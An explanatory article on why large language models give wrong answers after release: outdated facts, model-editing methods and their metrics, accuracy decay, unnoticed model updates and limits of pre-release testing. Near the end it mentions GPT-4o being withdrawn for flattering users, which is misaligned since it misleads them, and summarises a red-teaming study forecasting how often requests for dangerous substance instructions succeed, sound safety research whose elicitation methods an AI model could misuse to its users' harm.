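# Correcting errors that appear in large pre-trained models after training

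## What is a late-appearing error, and what would count as correcting it?

A large pre-trained model is a neural network that a developer trains once on a very large body of text and that people then use for months or years. Late-appearing errors are wrong outputs that come to light only during this use, because the world has changed since training or because users ask questions that no tester thought of. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a language model trained in 2019, which might still rate "Theresa May" as a more likely answer than "Boris Johnson" to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", although Johnson took office that July. The paper also reports a real case. T5-small, a small Google model that other researchers had trained further to answer questions, answered "Theresa May" both to that question and to "Who is the UK PM?". Mitchell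 and colleagues changed the model's internal numbers, using only the longer question and the answer they wanted, and the model then answered "Boris Johnson" to both.

That correction is itself now out of date. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, the country's seventh leader in ten years according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister after meeting with King Charles* (2026). The AI company Anthropic lists June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for its model Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date the model's launch to 1 September. Its training data therefore ended before Burnham's appointment, so the model was already out of date on this point when it was released.

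### What training leaves behind

A language model takes in text, cut into words or pieces of words known as tokens, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The numbers that determine this computation are the model's weights. Large models have billions of them, and most sit in feed-forward layers. Such a layer receives a list of numbers $q$ that represents the text so far, and transforms it in two steps:

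$$a = \mathrm{Act}(qK + b_k), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(q) = aV + b_v$$

Here $K$ and $V$ are tables of weights, $b_k$ and $b_v$ are further weights, and $\mathrm{Act}$ is a simple function that, roughly, keeps positive numbers and suppresses negative ones. *Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier research in treating the layer as a memory. Each column of $K$ is a key, and when the input matches a key well, the corresponding row of $V$ is added to the output with a large weight. For example, an input about the British prime minister would match certain keys, and the corresponding rows would push the output towards a particular name. This is an interpretation of the arithmetic, but much of the work on editing builds on it.

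Training sets the weights by means of a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. A common choice, and the one Mitchell and colleagues use, is

$$\ell(x, y, \theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to answer $y$ given input $x$. Suppose the model gives "Boris Johnson" a probability of 0.1. The loss is then about 2.3. At a probability of 0.8 it would be about 0.22. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Training moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction, then takes the next piece of text and does the same again.

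Pre-training runs this procedure over the whole body of text. Fine-tuning then runs it on a smaller set of examples, starting from the pre-trained weights. Current commercial models go through both stages. For example, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as pre-trained on large, diverse datasets and then given "substantial post-training" to make it a useful assistant.

Once the developer stops training a model, answering questions doesn't change its weights. However many users told the 2019 model that Boris Johnson had become prime minister, it would still answer "Theresa May" to the next user who asked. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes a model's knowledge as "thin on anything rare, recent, or niche", so the cutoff isn't sharp. A search tool can give the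 model a newer fact for one conversation, but it doesn't change the weights.

### Three origins of a late error

The prime minister case is an example of an outdated answer. "Theresa May" was correct when people wrote the training text, but she later left office. If a change like this comes after the model's release, no test before release could have caught the error, because the answer was still correct. If it comes between the end of the training data and the release, as Burnham's appointment did for Claude Fable 5.1, the answer is already wrong at release, and a test with up-to-date answers could expose it.

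A latent fault, by contrast, is an answer that was wrong from the start but went unnoticed because nobody had asked the question that exposes it. The same T5-small model answered "Narendra Modi" to "Who is the prime minister of India?" but "Satya Pal Malik", the name of an Indian state governor, to "Who is India's PM?". Modi had been in office since 2014. The right name was evidently in the weights, but only the first wording retrieved it. This was a weak model that got only about a quarter of its benchmark questions right, and Mitchell and colleagues say they had to hunt for questions it could answer correctly. Stronger models make such mistakes less often, which also makes the remaining ones harder to find.

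An update can also introduce errors. Mitchell and colleagues edited a larger model, T5-large, to correct its claim that the Indian carmaker Mahindra made the Opel Astra. The edit fixed that error, and the model still matched the Mustang with Ford and the Wrangler with Jeep, but it now named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf, both of which it had previously got right. Replacing the whole model carries a similar risk. When Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects without web access, it gave more correct answers than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also slightly more incorrect ones. Models could also decline to answer, so the new model must have declined less often.

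The origin of an error limits the possible repairs. Reverting to an earlier version of the model can undo an introduced error, because that version had the right answer. It can't fix an outdated answer, which needs a fact from outside the model. If the fault is latent, the correct fact may already be in the weights, as with Modi, and the repair then has to connect the question to it.

### The editing problem, stated exactly

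Researchers describe the task of correcting one answer as follows. The model is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into an output. Someone supplies an edit pair $(x_e, y_e)$: an input that the model gets wrong and the output it should give. In the example $x_e$ is "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and $y_e$ is "Boris Johnson". Around the pair lies its equivalence neighbourhood $N(x_e, y_e)$, the rephrasings of the question with their answers, such as "Who is the UK PM?". Far from it lies a set $O(x_e, y_e)$ of unrelated inputs; Mitchell and colleagues use "What team does Messi play for?". An editor takes the model and the pair and returns new weights $\theta_e$. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, write the ideal result as

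$$f_{\theta_e}(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \text{ is } x_e \text{ or a rephrasing of it} \\ f_\theta(x) & \text{if } x \in O(x_e, y_e). \end{cases}$$

Real edits fall short of this, and four metrics measure the gap. In the formulas below, $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over test cases, and $\arg\max_y$ is the answer with the highest probability.

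Reliability is success on the exact question that someone corrected:

$$\text{Reliability} = \mathbb{E}_{(x_e, y_e)}\, \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_y p_{\theta_e}(y \mid x_e) = y_e\}$$

For a single edit, this is 1 if the model now gives "Boris Johnson" and 0 if it does not. Researchers average the score over hundreds or thousands of edits.

Generality applies the same test to the rephrasings:

$$\text{Generality} = \mathbb{E}_{(x', y') \sim N(x_e, y_e)}\, \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_y p_{\theta_e}(y \mid x') = y'\}$$

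If the edited model answers "Boris Johnson" to eight out of ten phrasings of the question "Who runs the British government?", its generality on this edit is 0.8. Mitchell and colleagues combine results on the corrected question and its rephrasings into a single score called edit success.

Locality is the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay put:

$$\text{Locality} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim O(x_e, y_e)}\, \mathbb{1}\{f_{\theta_e}(x) = f_\theta(x)\}$$

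This is Yao and colleagues' test, but others use different ones. Mitchell and colleagues' formal definition compares the full probabilities before and after the edit, so it also detects shifts too small to change the top answer. Huang and colleagues require the edited model to answer irrelevant inputs correctly, even where the original model was wrong. For example, T5-small answered a version of the Messi question with "Barcelona", which was also out of date. An edit about the prime minister that leaves "Barcelona" in place passes Yao and colleagues' test but fails Huang and colleagues' test, because the answer is still wrong.

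Portability is success on questions whose answers follow from the new fact. If $P(x_e, y_e)$ is a set of such questions with their answers,

$$\text{Portability} = \mathbb{E}_{(x', y') \sim P(x_e, y_e)}\, \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_y p_{\theta_e}(y \mid x') = y'\}$$

Mitchell and colleagues saw the need for something like this in 2021, when they asked whether a model edited to name Johnson would correctly answer "Is Boris Johnson a private citizen?". Yao and colleagues turned the idea into a test. In one case, they change the university that the engineer Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, and the model should then place his student years in Ann Arbor rather than Dublin.

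These questions need to be chosen carefully. A survey, *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), suggests following an edit to the name of the US president by asking which party the president belongs to. The same question would be useless for the UK prime minister in 2019, when Johnson replaced May, because both are Conservatives and a model that had learned nothing would pass. "In what year was the UK prime minister born?" is a better question because the answer must change from 1956 to 1964. It also shows why $O$ cannot contain everything outside the neighbourhood. The birth-year question is not a rephrasing of the original, but its answer must still change, so a locality test that included it would penalise a successful edit.

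Papers still use these four measures, sometimes under the names efficacy, generalization, specificity and portability. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) reports all four and their simple average. It scores answers token by token, so an answer with only half of a name correct can receive half the credit.

For a model that receives many corrections in a row, Huang and colleagues add the condition that a new edit must not undo earlier ones. This condition can only cover corrections that are still true. The correct answer to "Who is the British prime minister?" has changed from Johnson to Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and then Burnham, so each new edit has to replace the one before it.

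### Why the aims conflict

Each measure is easy to satisfy alone. A lookup table that intercepts the exact string "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and returns "Boris Johnson" has perfect reliability and perfect locality, but as Huang and colleagues point out, it fails at the slightest rewording. A model that answered "Boris Johnson" to everything would have perfect reliability and generality, but a locality of about zero. It is harder to make a correction apply to only the right questions, especially among those close to the corrected one. The correction should change the answer to "Who leads the British government?" but not to "Who was the UK prime minister in 2018?", which shares most of its words with the original question but whose answer is still Theresa May.

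The arithmetic of a weight change shows why the boundary tends to slip. Take one table of weights $W$ that turns an input $u$ into an output $Wu$. Mitchell and colleagues show that the gradient of the loss for a single example has the form $\delta u^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to that output. One training step of size $\alpha$ gives $W' = W - \alpha\,\delta u^\top$. Now a different question arrives at the same layer as $u'$:

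$$W'u' = Wu' - \alpha\,(u \cdot u')\,\delta$$

The correction pushes the output for the new question along the same direction $\delta$, by an amount proportional to $u \cdot u'$, which measures how closely the two inputs align. This product should be large for a rephrasing, where the editor wants the push, but it is probably large for the question about 2018 too. Only inputs at right angles to $u$ are unaffected. A full model has many layers and sums over many tokens, but it also uses the same weights for all questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the one corrected pair does nothing to preserve other answers, because its loss includes no other question.

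Yao and colleagues measured the result on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They used CounterFact, a collection of invented facts to be written into a model. The scores are percentages.

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of selected layers | 99.90 | 97.53 | 1.02 |
| KE (a trained network predicts the weight change) | 13.40 | 11.00 | 94.38 |
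| ROME (locates one layer and rewrites it) | 99.80 | 86.63 | 93.61 |
| MEMIT (spreads the change over several layers) | 99.90 | 73.13 | 97.17 |
| SERAC (keeps corrections outside the weights) | 99.78 | 99.41 | 98.89 |

Fine-tuning taught the model almost every new fact and its rephrasings, but it also changed nearly every neighbouring answer. Its three scores still average 66, which hides that failure. MEMIT changed fewer neighbouring answers than ROME but also got fewer rephrasings right. SERAC seems to avoid this trade-off, but it did poorly on portability, scoring below 20 per cent on each of the three kinds of implied question that Yao and colleagues tried.

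A locality score also depends on which questions count as unrelated. CounterFact draws them from the same kind of facts as the edits, while zsRE, the other collection that Yao and colleagues used, takes them from a separate set of general questions. The same fine-tuning method kept 1 per cent of answers on CounterFact and 37 per cent on zsRE. Transformer-Patcher, the method of Huang and colleagues, scored 8 per cent on CounterFact and 96 per cent on zsRE. High locality on distant questions is therefore weak evidence about closely related ones, which an edit is most likely to damage. For example, after Mitchell and colleagues corrected the name of Mexico's president, their model gave the same name for the vice president.

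The same editor can also change answers it should leave alone and fail to change ones it should correct. The editor that spread the answer "Opel" to the Golf also taught the same model that Skidmore, Owings & Merrill designed the Burj Khalifa. The model answered correctly when asked what firm was behind the design, but still gave the Jumeirah Group when asked "What firm did the Burj Khalifa?"

### Four families of repair

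One family of methods edits the weights directly. MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, does this with a small trained network that turns the gradient of one correction into a targeted change, while other methods find the layers where the model seems to recall a fact and rewrite those. Another family leaves the weights alone and stores the correction beside the model, to be looked up when a relevant question comes in. Further training is the oldest option. Its most thorough form, training again on the original data with the corrected examples added, performs well according to Huang and colleagues but takes a great deal of time and computing. Finally, the developer can return to an earlier version or give the released model written instructions. Willison (2026) quotes such an instruction from Claude Opus 5's system prompt, the text Anthropic places before each conversation. In it, Anthropic tells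 the model that US export controls led the company to suspend access to two other models on 12 June 2026 and that access returned on 1 July, both after the model's training data ends. Anthropic adds that the situation may have changed since, and that the model should check for newer information when it can search.

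## Why do answers that were right become wrong?

A model can lose accuracy while its weights stay exactly as they were. Take all the questions that users ask at time $t$. Let $w_t(x)$ be the share of them that are question $x$, $y_t(x)$ the correct answer at that time, and $f_t(x)$ the answer the model gives. Its accuracy is then

$$A(t) = \sum_x w_t(x)\,\mathbb{1}\{f_t(x) = y_t(x)\}.$$

Everything on the right-hand side depends on time. The fact $y_t$ changes when a prime minister leaves office. The mix of questions $w_t$ changes when people start asking about a disease that the training text hardly mentions, which lowers average accuracy even though no single answer has changed. The developer may also replace the model $f_t$ with an updated version under the same name. Studies of news text usually measure changed facts and changed questions together, because both occur at once in news.

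### How fast accuracy decays

Researchers used to shuffle a collection of text and hold some of it back for testing, so the test text came from the same years as the training text. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this practice flattered the models. They trained a language model with 287 million weights on documents up to September 2017 and tested it on 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019. A control model had the same design and the same amount of training text, but part of that text came from the test years. The score was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word:

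$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(v_i \mid v_1, \dots, v_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $v_1, \dots, v_N$ are the words of the test text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones.

| Test text | Control model | Model trained to September 2017 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT collection) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
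| News (larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The gap widened as the test documents moved further from the training period. It grew fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. Perplexity was about 110 on 287 words that were new or had suddenly become common, such as "Novichok", compared with 22 on all words. It fell from 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document to 76 the second time, provided that the first occurrence was still within the model's input. The model could evidently copy a new word from its input without any change to its weights.

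The same contrast appeared in question answering. Lazaridou and colleagues wrote 438 questions about who held which government post, and tested them on models whose training text ended in different years from 2012 to 2019. Accuracy on the questions about 2019 fell substantially as the training text got older. When they instead gave the models a 2009 news article with each question, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained on text up to the end of 2009.

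Using a larger model didn't stop performance from declining over time. A model with 448 million weights had 5.5 per cent lower perplexity overall than the smaller model, but its perplexity rose at a statistically indistinguishable rate. By late 2019 the smaller control model, trained on more recent text, outperformed the larger one. Continual updating helped more. When the model took a few training steps on new documents as they arrived, its perplexity on scientific abstracts fell from 23.07 to 20.98, below the control's. The updates slowed the decline on the two news collections but didn't stop it. They also made the model worse on old text, an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier knowledge through later training.

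Perplexity is a poor guide to how much a user would notice. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) therefore tested GPT-2, a small language model, on eight practical tasks. They kept each test set fixed and varied only the period that the labelled fine-tuning examples came from. Over five years, the drop in F1 score ranged from about 1 point for predicting the star rating of a Yelp review to about 40 points for predicting a US politician's party from a tweet. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

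On the tweet task, newer unlabelled text helped much less than newer labels. A model fine-tuned on tweets from 2015 scored 48.4 on tweets from 2020, about the same as random guessing. Fine-tuning on labelled tweets from 2020 gave 78.0. Luu and colleagues also tried continued pre-training, in which the model reads unlabelled tweets from 2020 before it learns the task from the 2015 labels, but this raised the score only to 50.8. Part of the problem was that Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed.

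On another task, classifying scientific terms, continued pre-training helped much more, but nearly all of the gain came from training on scientific text rather than from how recent the text was. Recent papers raised the score from 57.2 to 66.8, and papers from 1980–1999 raised it to 66.4.

These are old, small models, and an increase from 287 to 448 million weights is a modest test of size, but newer work suggests the same. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested several dozen models without web access on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the reference answer. On the oldest events, Google's Gemma 3 averaged 1.11 with 27 billion weights and 0.36 with 4 billion. On events after each model's last measured drop in knowledge, the averages were 0.13 and 0.14.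 The larger model declined to answer more often on these later events, though, 46 per cent of the time against 13 per cent, which is at least safer.

Newer models don't necessarily stay accurate for longer either. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) reports results from FreshBench, a test built from dated papers, news and Wikipedia edits, in which newer models were more capable but often declined faster on questions about the future.

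*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes an extreme case in which models were trained only on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. The largest model needed about 3.1 more bits per byte to predict vocabulary from after 1918 than vocabulary from its training period. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap, so the later words aren't inherently harder to predict.

### Why a model has no single cutoff

A developer usually gives one knowledge cutoff for a whole model, but the training text comes from many sources, each with its own dates. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) looked for the date that a model's knowledge of one source actually reflects. They collected a version of each of the 5,000 most-edited Wikipedia pages for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, then measured a model's perplexity on each month's versions. The month with the lowest perplexity, whose wording the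 model predicts best, is its effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Three families of models trained on a collection called the Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the collection's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama, another open model, had a 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, yet its effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in that data were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because a crawl made in 2023 still picks up pages that copied Wikipedia years earlier. Developers' duplicate filters missed many copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. Even a collection that excluded all of wikipedia.org contained Wikipedia text from other sites.

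The loss function explains why the number of copies matters. Suppose that 80 per cent of the training passages name one person as prime minister and 20 per cent name the successor, with nothing in the text to tell the model which is newer. If the model gives the older name probability $p$, its average loss is

$$-0.8 \log p - 0.2 \log(1 - p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.8$. The model will then give the outdated name as its answer although it has read the new one many times. Dates and other context in real text make the outcome less mechanical, but the pull is towards whatever the text repeats most. A developer can use the same effect deliberately. The Pile's builders included their Wikipedia copy three times over, and when Cheng and colleagues tested models trained on a version without the repeats, the effective cutoff moved earlier.

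In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) compared this method's estimates with the documented end of the training data for 13 models and found an average error of 2.71 years. The method is therefore a poor guide to when training data ends, but it may still be right about Wikipedia, which it is meant to date. Van Adrichem and colleagues got within 0.85 years by giving a model the opening "In 2019 there", varying the year, and noting where the most likely next verb switched from "was" to "is" or "will". For two OLMo2 models, this switch came in 2021 and 2022 after the main stage of pre-training, and in 2023 and 2024 after a second stage on a smaller, selected set of text. So training in stages can itself leave several dates in one model.

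Pęzik and colleagues looked for such dates in commercial models. They put the scores in order of event date and used a statistical procedure to find the points where the average dropped abruptly. Many models had two. They compared these dates with the developer's stated cutoff and with the model's own answer when asked:

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
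| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion weights) | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

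Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model's main training used text up to early 2023 and that it was later trained on a smaller amount of newer text.

The earlier date is uncertain. The model declined 28.7 per cent of questions in the oldest period and 46.8 per cent in the middle one. If a refusal scores zero, the model averaged about 1.75 in both periods on the questions it attempted, so the drop in early 2023 would come almost entirely from extra refusals, not extra mistakes. At least eleven models from nine companies also have a drop between 19 and 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a training stage in the same week. The models may share a source of web text that thins out at that point, or the questions may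 get harder there. The late drops are much larger and vary from model to model, as real cutoffs should.

Telling a model today's date doesn't ensure that it writes as if that were the date. When van Adrichem and colleagues stated a year in the prompt, the models gave that year as the current one in 94.6 per cent of cases, but the year implied by the models' verbs matched it in only 1.7 per cent.

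### Where facts expire: law and medicine

An outdated answer about law can be harder to spot than one about a politician, because the old rule can look just as plausible as the new one. Prior and colleagues had a language model write questions about German statutes whose answers depend on which version of a provision applies, and legal experts kept 312 of the 697 questions. One concerns a tenant who objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The German Civil Code required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since 1 January 2025.

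For 115 of the questions, the relevant amendment came after 1 November 2024, too late to be in the training data of ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The table gives the percentage of these questions on which each model reached the fully correct outcome. Retrieval here means looking up only the statute text in force on the date of the case and adding it to the model's input.

| Information available | ChatGPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
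|---|---|---|
| The model's weights only | 40.0 | 24.3 |
| Web search | 47.0 | 63.5 |
| Retrieval from dated statutes (two variants) | 83.5 and 83.5 | 83.5 and 87.0 |

The scores in the top row overstate how well the models did. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right, and without outside text neither model earned full marks for its legal reasoning on any question. The models had instructions to decline if they lacked enough information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did.

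Expired law still matters, however, because courts judge many cases by the rules in force when the events happened. Another question asks whether a police officer could order a blood test from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without going to an available judge. The officer could not, but an amendment that August changed the rule. On 113 questions of this kind, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35 per cent of the time from its weights alone, 64 per cent with web search and 81 per cent with the better form of retrieval. Web search did markedly worse on cases from before late 2014 than on later ones, probably because it tends to bring up the current version of a statute. Overwriting the old rule with the new one would therefore introduce new errors, so the correction has to include the date from which the new rule applies.

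Medical answers can also become wrong when new trials reverse earlier conclusions. Prior and colleagues cite work by Vladika and colleagues, who tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that needed the latest conclusion, and the models often gave the older one. Vladika and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of older literature in the training text. Cheng and colleagues found the same imbalance in copies of Wikipedia.

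Users may not realise that the answer to a question depends on the date. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action, its answer was based on older, less protective US standards and contained no expression of doubt. It left out the fact that the European Union had adopted that level as a limit in February 2024. The example is partly about jurisdiction, because the European limit would not bind an American employer, but nothing in the answer would have prompted a European employer to check.

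### When the developer changes the model

An online service may also switch its users to a different model without their noticing. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The first release of their paper reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. But Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

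All 500 numbers in that first test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "not prime", without doing any arithmetic. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and concluded that only the default guess had changed, from "prime" in March to "composite" in June. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires in pre-training, from its behaviour, which fine-tuning can change cheaply and often. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found no evidence of lost capability, though users might need slightly different prompts to bring it out.

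Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 composites. Accuracy fell from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent in June, when the model called almost every number composite. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor about June, but not quite about March, since a fixed guess can't score 84 per cent on a balanced test. The prompt had asked the model to think step by step. The March version did so, in answers averaging 638 characters, but the June version skipped the steps and its answers averaged about 4. Without the request for steps, the March version scored only 59.6 per cent. So the update mainly stopped the model from working through the problem when asked. The model may well have kept the ability to do so, but anyone who kept using the same prompt got new wrong answers.

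On the programming test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as they stood and passed their tests fell from 52 per cent for the March version to 10 per cent for the June version. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which display neatly on a web page but stop the code from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version passed 70 per cent, against 52 per cent for March. The model had become better at programming, but its new formatting broke any software that ran its output directly.

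Updates can also change how a model treats users. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered them. Many answers can change even when average accuracy stays about the same. On a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent between March and June 2023, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed because the update corrected some mistakes and introduced others.

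## Why do tests before release miss these errors, and what finds them later?

Developers test a model before release by giving it questions with known answers and counting its mistakes. A test at time $t_0$ can at best estimate the accuracy $A(t_0)$, so it can't catch an answer that becomes wrong later. A larger test set would only make that estimate more precise. The test questions are often no newer than the training data, because developers hold them back from the same collection. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a good score on such a set guarantees good average performance on future data from the same source. This guarantee no longer holds once the facts or the questions change.

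### Models that tie on the test

D'Amour and colleagues mainly studied a different gap, which would exist even if the world did not change. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out test data. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which therefore has many solutions.

Suppose a model predicts $y$ from two measurements by the formula $\hat{y} = a x_1 + b x_2$, and $x_1 = x_2 = y$ throughout the training and test data. Any model with $a + b = 1$ then predicts perfectly on both. If $x_1$ still equals $y$ in use but $x_2$ is always zero, the prediction becomes $a y$. A model with $a = 1$ is still perfect, but one with $a = 0$ always outputs zero. The test could not have distinguished these two models, and which one training produces may depend on its random starting values.

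To see whether this happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues took the kinds of systems that companies deploy for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' health records. They trained each system several times, changing only a detail that should not matter, such as the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. The resulting models scored about the same on the ordinary test. D'Amour and colleagues then gave them stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check one kind of behaviour. Such a test might compare accuracy across groups of people, add noise to pictures, or change a detail of the input that should not affect the answer. In all the applications, models with similar scores on the ordinary test performed differently on the stress tests.

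The models differed from one another and didn't all get worse together, as they would have if the training data were misleading. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. Any model that did well on those pictures would use the ink, whatever its seed. When copies differ, the training data allow a well-behaved model, and the developer could choose it if a test for the right behaviour existed.

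A test can catch an error only if somebody thinks to write it. Asking T5-small both "Who is the prime minister of India?" and "Who is India's PM?" would have exposed its mistake about Modi. But nobody can write such a pair for every question, and whole kinds of behaviour can go unchecked, as OpenAI found in 2025 when its release tests missed GPT-4o's flattery. It is less clear how much the random seed matters for today's large language models, because the 2020 experiments used smaller, specialised systems and training a frontier model many times to compare the copies would be very expensive.

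### Failures too rare for the sample

Some faults escape a test simply because they are rare. Suppose that a model fails on one question in 100,000, at random, and that the developer tests it on 10,000 questions drawn from the same mix that users will ask. The chance that the test contains no failure at all is

$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

So the model gets through the test without a failure about nine times out of ten. If users then ask it 100 million questions a day, it fails about 1,000 times a day.

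The developer would need about 300,000 questions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault even once. A clean result on 10,000 questions shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which leaves room for 30,000 failures a day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges in a note added that September that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

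Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more out of a small test than a count of failures. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so one question can produce a harmless answer ninety-nine times and a harmful one the hundredth time. They therefore measure each question's elicitation probability, the probability $p_i$ that question $i$ produces the unwanted behaviour. If users ask $n$ questions once each, the probability of at least one failure is

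$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

A few questions with unusually high $p_i$ often account for most of this risk. A small test probably won't include the worst of them, but it does show how quickly the highest values rise as the sample grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one question in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each $p_i$ into a score $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest scores grow in a straight line with $\log n$. This is equivalent to

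$$-\log Q(n) = C\, n^{-k}$$

for some constants $C$ and $k$. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of questions expected in use.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its size, and by the formula it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of questions. The worst question in 10,000 should then have a probability of about $10^{-2.67}$, or 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about $10^{-1.78}$, or 1 in 60. A developer who had never seen the model fail would therefore have reason to expect a failure soon.

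Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each substance. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, and compared the forecast with the real value. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the real value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was less accurate. Its forecasts were also too low 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the main method. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind because they make the model look safer than it is.

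These forecasts are rough. The main method's average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Most of these experiments used the probability of one exact sentence, which is easy to compute but isn't quite what a developer wants to know. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 complete answers to each request and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time.

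To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and users' questions come from the same distribution and differ only in number. They suggest drawing the test from past usage or a small trial release, but note that a trial release doesn't account for changes over time, which cause outdated answers. People who attack a model also change their methods when the old ones fail. The developer has to specify a behaviour before measuring its probability, so the method can show that a known kind of fault will be more common than the test suggests, but it can't discover a new kind. The largest gap in the experiments was a factor of 1,000, while going from 10,000 test questions to 100 million questions in a single day is a factor of 10,000. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far, but they couldn't check.

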